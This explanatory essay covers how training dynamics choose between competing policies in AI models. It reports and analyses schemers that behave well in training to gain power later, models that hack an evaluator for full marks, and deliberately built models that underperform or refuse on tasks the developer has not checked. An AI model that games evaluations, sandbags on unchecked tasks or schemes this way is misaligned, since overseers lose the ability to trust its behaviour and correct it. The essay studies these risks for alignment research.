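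Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, watched one policy replace another in a simulated grid. An agent had to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent's behaviour developed in three phases:

1. It moved up and left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
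2. It headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

The early policies differed from the final one in goal as well as skill, since they led the agent to a place rather than to an object. Anyone who stopped the run in the second phase would have found a competent agent with the wrong goal.

At each transition, the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best achievable reward) dropped sharply while its local learning coefficient, singular learning theory's measure of complexity, rose. Elliott and colleagues had predicted this by extending the theory from supervised learning to learning from rewards.

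Rare distinguishing cases delay such a switch. In the earlier invented example, a Bayesian learner moved from the simple solution to the complex one after about 4,170 examples. If distinguishing cases become ten times rarer and the loss gap shrinks to a tenth, the learner needs about 54,500. With no gap, it never switches, however much data it sees. These numbers are not predictions for SGD. The grid experiment also gave the agent far more distinguishing cases than a developer might have for honesty.

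Training can also select between policies that a language model has already learned. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters about equally often. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refused those labelled "Distribution: B", while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. They then used reinforcement learning on the A questions only. After this, the model imitated Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on the A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on the B questions.

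Alice won because she scored better than Bob on the training questions, and training didn't penalise her refusals on other questions. Barzdukas and colleagues built another mixture whose behaviour depended on the year mentioned in the task. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027 tasks. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance on that year but not on 2027. If a model can tell which tasks the developer has checked, each round of training on cases that distinguish between policies may select one that behaves well only on the tasks checked so far. The researchers deliberately constructed these policies, so the experiment shows that this failure is possible, not that ordinary training produces it.

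### When the evaluator prefers the imitation

Under the same equations, training favours the imitation if wrong labels give it a higher average score. Geodesic simulates a model that can complete 80% of its tasks faithfully but also has a hack that always earns full marks. When the hack starts out rare, the model first learns to do the tasks properly. With enough further training, it switches to the hack.

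Suppose the model already uses only these two policies, and the hack starts with a 1% share. The reward gap is 0.2, so by the formula for two policies, the hack reaches 50% after about 270 steps. After 200 steps it still has only about 4%. A developer who stopped there would have a mostly faithful model and little warning that the hack would reach 50% in another 70 steps. If the hack started at 0.1%, it would take about 2,500 steps to reach 50%.

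In this example, the model learns the intended policy first but later replaces it, so honesty won't necessarily last just because it is quick to learn. To prevent this, the developer has to stop training early or correct the evaluator. Stopping early is riskier than the smooth calculation suggests. When Geodesic used small samples, the model in some runs found the hack early and kept using it, even from starting points that had looked safe.

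### When the order of learning has a lasting effect

Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes two ways training might work. Under high *path dependence*, runs of the same training process can produce very different models, depending on what each model learned along the way. Under low path dependence, they all produce much the same model, usually the simplest one that fits the data.

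Hubinger finds evidence for both high and low path dependence. When researchers fine-tuned several copies of BERT, an older language model, on the same data, some copies generalised very differently from others. Identical reinforcement learning setups also sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Other evidence points to low path dependence. Grokking networks reach the same algorithm despite what they learned first, and Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent tends to find particular solutions about as often as drawing random weights until some fit the data would. In 2022, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both were real possibilities.

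The order of training clearly mattered in a more recent experiment. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They trained 12 agents on a single goal and 96 on one goal and then another, with three million steps for each goal. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

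Features of the first goal still attracted the agents after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't have them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value it more strongly and valued the new feature less than they would have otherwise. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation. Reversing the order of the two stages could substantially change an agent's final preferences.

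But the mazes in these runs contained only the current goal, so staying attracted to the old one didn't lower an agent's score. Training therefore had almost no cases that distinguished agents that kept the old goal from agents that dropped it, and the result doesn't show that old goals would survive if pursuing them lowered the score. It does suggest that a developer might benefit from training honesty before other goals that would compete with it.

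Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers how much the path of training matters for schemers, which are models that behave well in training as a way to gain power later. Carlsmith points out that SGD might gradually undo whichever policy came first, whereas the usual worry is that a schemer appears early and then prevents training from changing it. A schemer has to make the extra effort of working out when to cooperate and when to defect, so training might slowly turn it into a model that just seeks reward in the current task. Or the reward-seeker might come first, and training might turn it into a schemer because a schemer can have a simpler goal. If training lasts long enough and favours one of these policies strongly enough, the order in which they appear makes no difference.

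However, the preference for simple goals could be very weak. Carlsmith estimates that a model with a trillion parameters needs at most about a million of them to represent a concept such as honesty. Even a schemer needs that concept to understand what its trainers want, so it saves only the extra parameters needed to turn the concept into a goal. In one rough calculation, Carlsmith puts this saving at 50 parameters or fewer, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

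Carlsmith doesn't convert this saving into a score. But if a simpler goal were worth an extra millionth of a point, its share would take about 54 million steps to grow from 1% to 50%, according to the formula for two policies. So a preference might have no visible effect in a real training run even if it would decide the outcome of an endless one.

### Counting possible policies

Some pessimists expect deception because more goals lead to it than to alignment. *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* argues that only a few goals match what the developers want, while a great many others would give a model reason to behave well during training. A randomly chosen well-behaved model would therefore probably be deceptive. The post treats deception as the default outcome unless someone can show that SGD systematically favours aligned models.

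Counting alone doesn't give a selection probability, because training may be much more likely to find some policies than others. The probability of ending with some policy of a given kind is

$$N \times \bar p$$

where $N$ is the number of policies of that kind and $\bar p$ is the average chance of ending with any particular one. A million deceptive policies with a chance of one in ten million each add up to only 10%, while a single honest policy might have a chance of 40%. Defenders of the counting argument reply that unwanted policies still dominate under any reasonable weighting. The dispute then becomes one about the weights, which depend on learning speed, coverage and the evaluator's scores.

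Scheming could also be easier to reach because it has many versions. Carlsmith notes that if many goals lead to scheming, one of them is probably close to whatever goal a model already has. For example, a model that wants gold coins in the current task would only need to start wanting them after the task as well. But SGD moves in small steps, so it can make this change only if each step raises the score. Earlier training has also pushed the model towards the intended goal, so that goal may be just as close.

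### How long an advantage lasts

Learning speed can affect selection even when two policies would eventually score the same. *Physics of RL* explores this for reward-seeking. It uses the share $p$ of attempts that involve reward-seeking, the average score $s_{\text{seek}}$ of those attempts, and the average score $s_{\text{local}}$ of the rest. The *skill gap* is the difference between the two scores. The post assumes both kinds of attempt can eventually reach a perfect score.

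It represents each of the three quantities by an adjustable number passed through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Differentiating the expected reward then gives these slopes for the three numbers:

| Quantity | Slope of the expected reward |
|---|---|
| Share of reward-seeking, $p$ | $p(1-p)(s_{\text{seek}} - s_{\text{local}})$ |
| Skill with reward-seeking | $p\,s_{\text{seek}}(1-s_{\text{seek}})$ |
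| Skill without it | $(1-p)\,s_{\text{local}}(1-s_{\text{local}})$ |

How far each number moves also depends on how easily it is learned. When reward-seeking makes up 1% of attempts, the ordinary way of doing the task gets 99 times as much practice. If the ordinary way improves fast enough, the skill gap closes before reward-seeking becomes common. In a single training environment, reward-seeking can win either by starting with an advantage that the ordinary skill is slow to close, or by starting level and improving quickly enough to pull ahead.

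A simpler rule shows how much timing matters. Suppose the log-odds of reward-seeking rise at each step by its score advantage over the ordinary skill. If reward-seeking starts with a 1% share, its log-odds are −4.6, and a constant advantage of 0.1 brings them to zero, or even odds, after about 46 steps. If the ordinary skill catches up after 20 steps, the log-odds have risen by only 2, and reward-seeking's share stops growing near 7%. If catching up takes 100 steps, reward-seeking ends with a share of more than 99%.

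Under this rule, the final log-odds equal the starting log-odds plus the sum of the advantages at every step. An advantage that shrinks steadily from 0.1 to zero over 40 steps has the same total effect as one that stays at 0.1 for 20 steps. Learning the intended behaviour faster therefore reduces the final share of reward-seeking, even though both behaviours would eventually score perfectly.

Training on more environments can prolong or strengthen the advantage. The post considers a case where reward-seeking learned in one environment transfers well to others, but ordinary skills hardly transfer at all. Under the simple rule with complete transfer, training on $n$ environments in parallel pushes the share of reward-seeking $n$ times as hard, while the ordinary skill in each environment still takes 20 steps to catch up.

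| Environments | Final share of reward-seeking, starting from 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 97% |

The simple rule overstates how quickly rare behaviour is learned, because it gives reward-seeking the same push however seldom the model tries it. Under the softmax formula for two policies, with a step size of 1, reward-seeking needs about 27 environments to grow from a 1% share to 50%, and about 250 to get there from 0.1%. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar pattern. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the number of environments needed against the starting share falls roughly on a straight line, as one would expect if the number grows as a power of the behaviour's rarity. Under the simple rule, it grows only with the logarithm of that rarity.

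The post's prediction that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely depends on reward-seeking scoring better on average at first and transferring at least as well as ordinary skills. It also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts at it. If those attempts improved too, the gap in score would be harder to close through ordinary skill, and reward-seeking would be more likely to win out.

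A commenter argues in the opposite direction. Reasoning about reward takes extra computation, and a model that needs the ordinary skill anyway may gain nothing by adding it. A developer who penalises long reasoning would increase that disadvantage. The post proposes fine-tuning language models to set the skill gap and the starting share, then checking whether training follows the predicted curves.

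The equations aren't specific to reward-seeking, so honest reporting could spread across environments in the same way if evaluators caught false reports in many of them. But if the model learned after 20 steps to pass those checks by imitating honest reports, honesty that started at 1% with the same advantage in a single environment would also stall near 7%.
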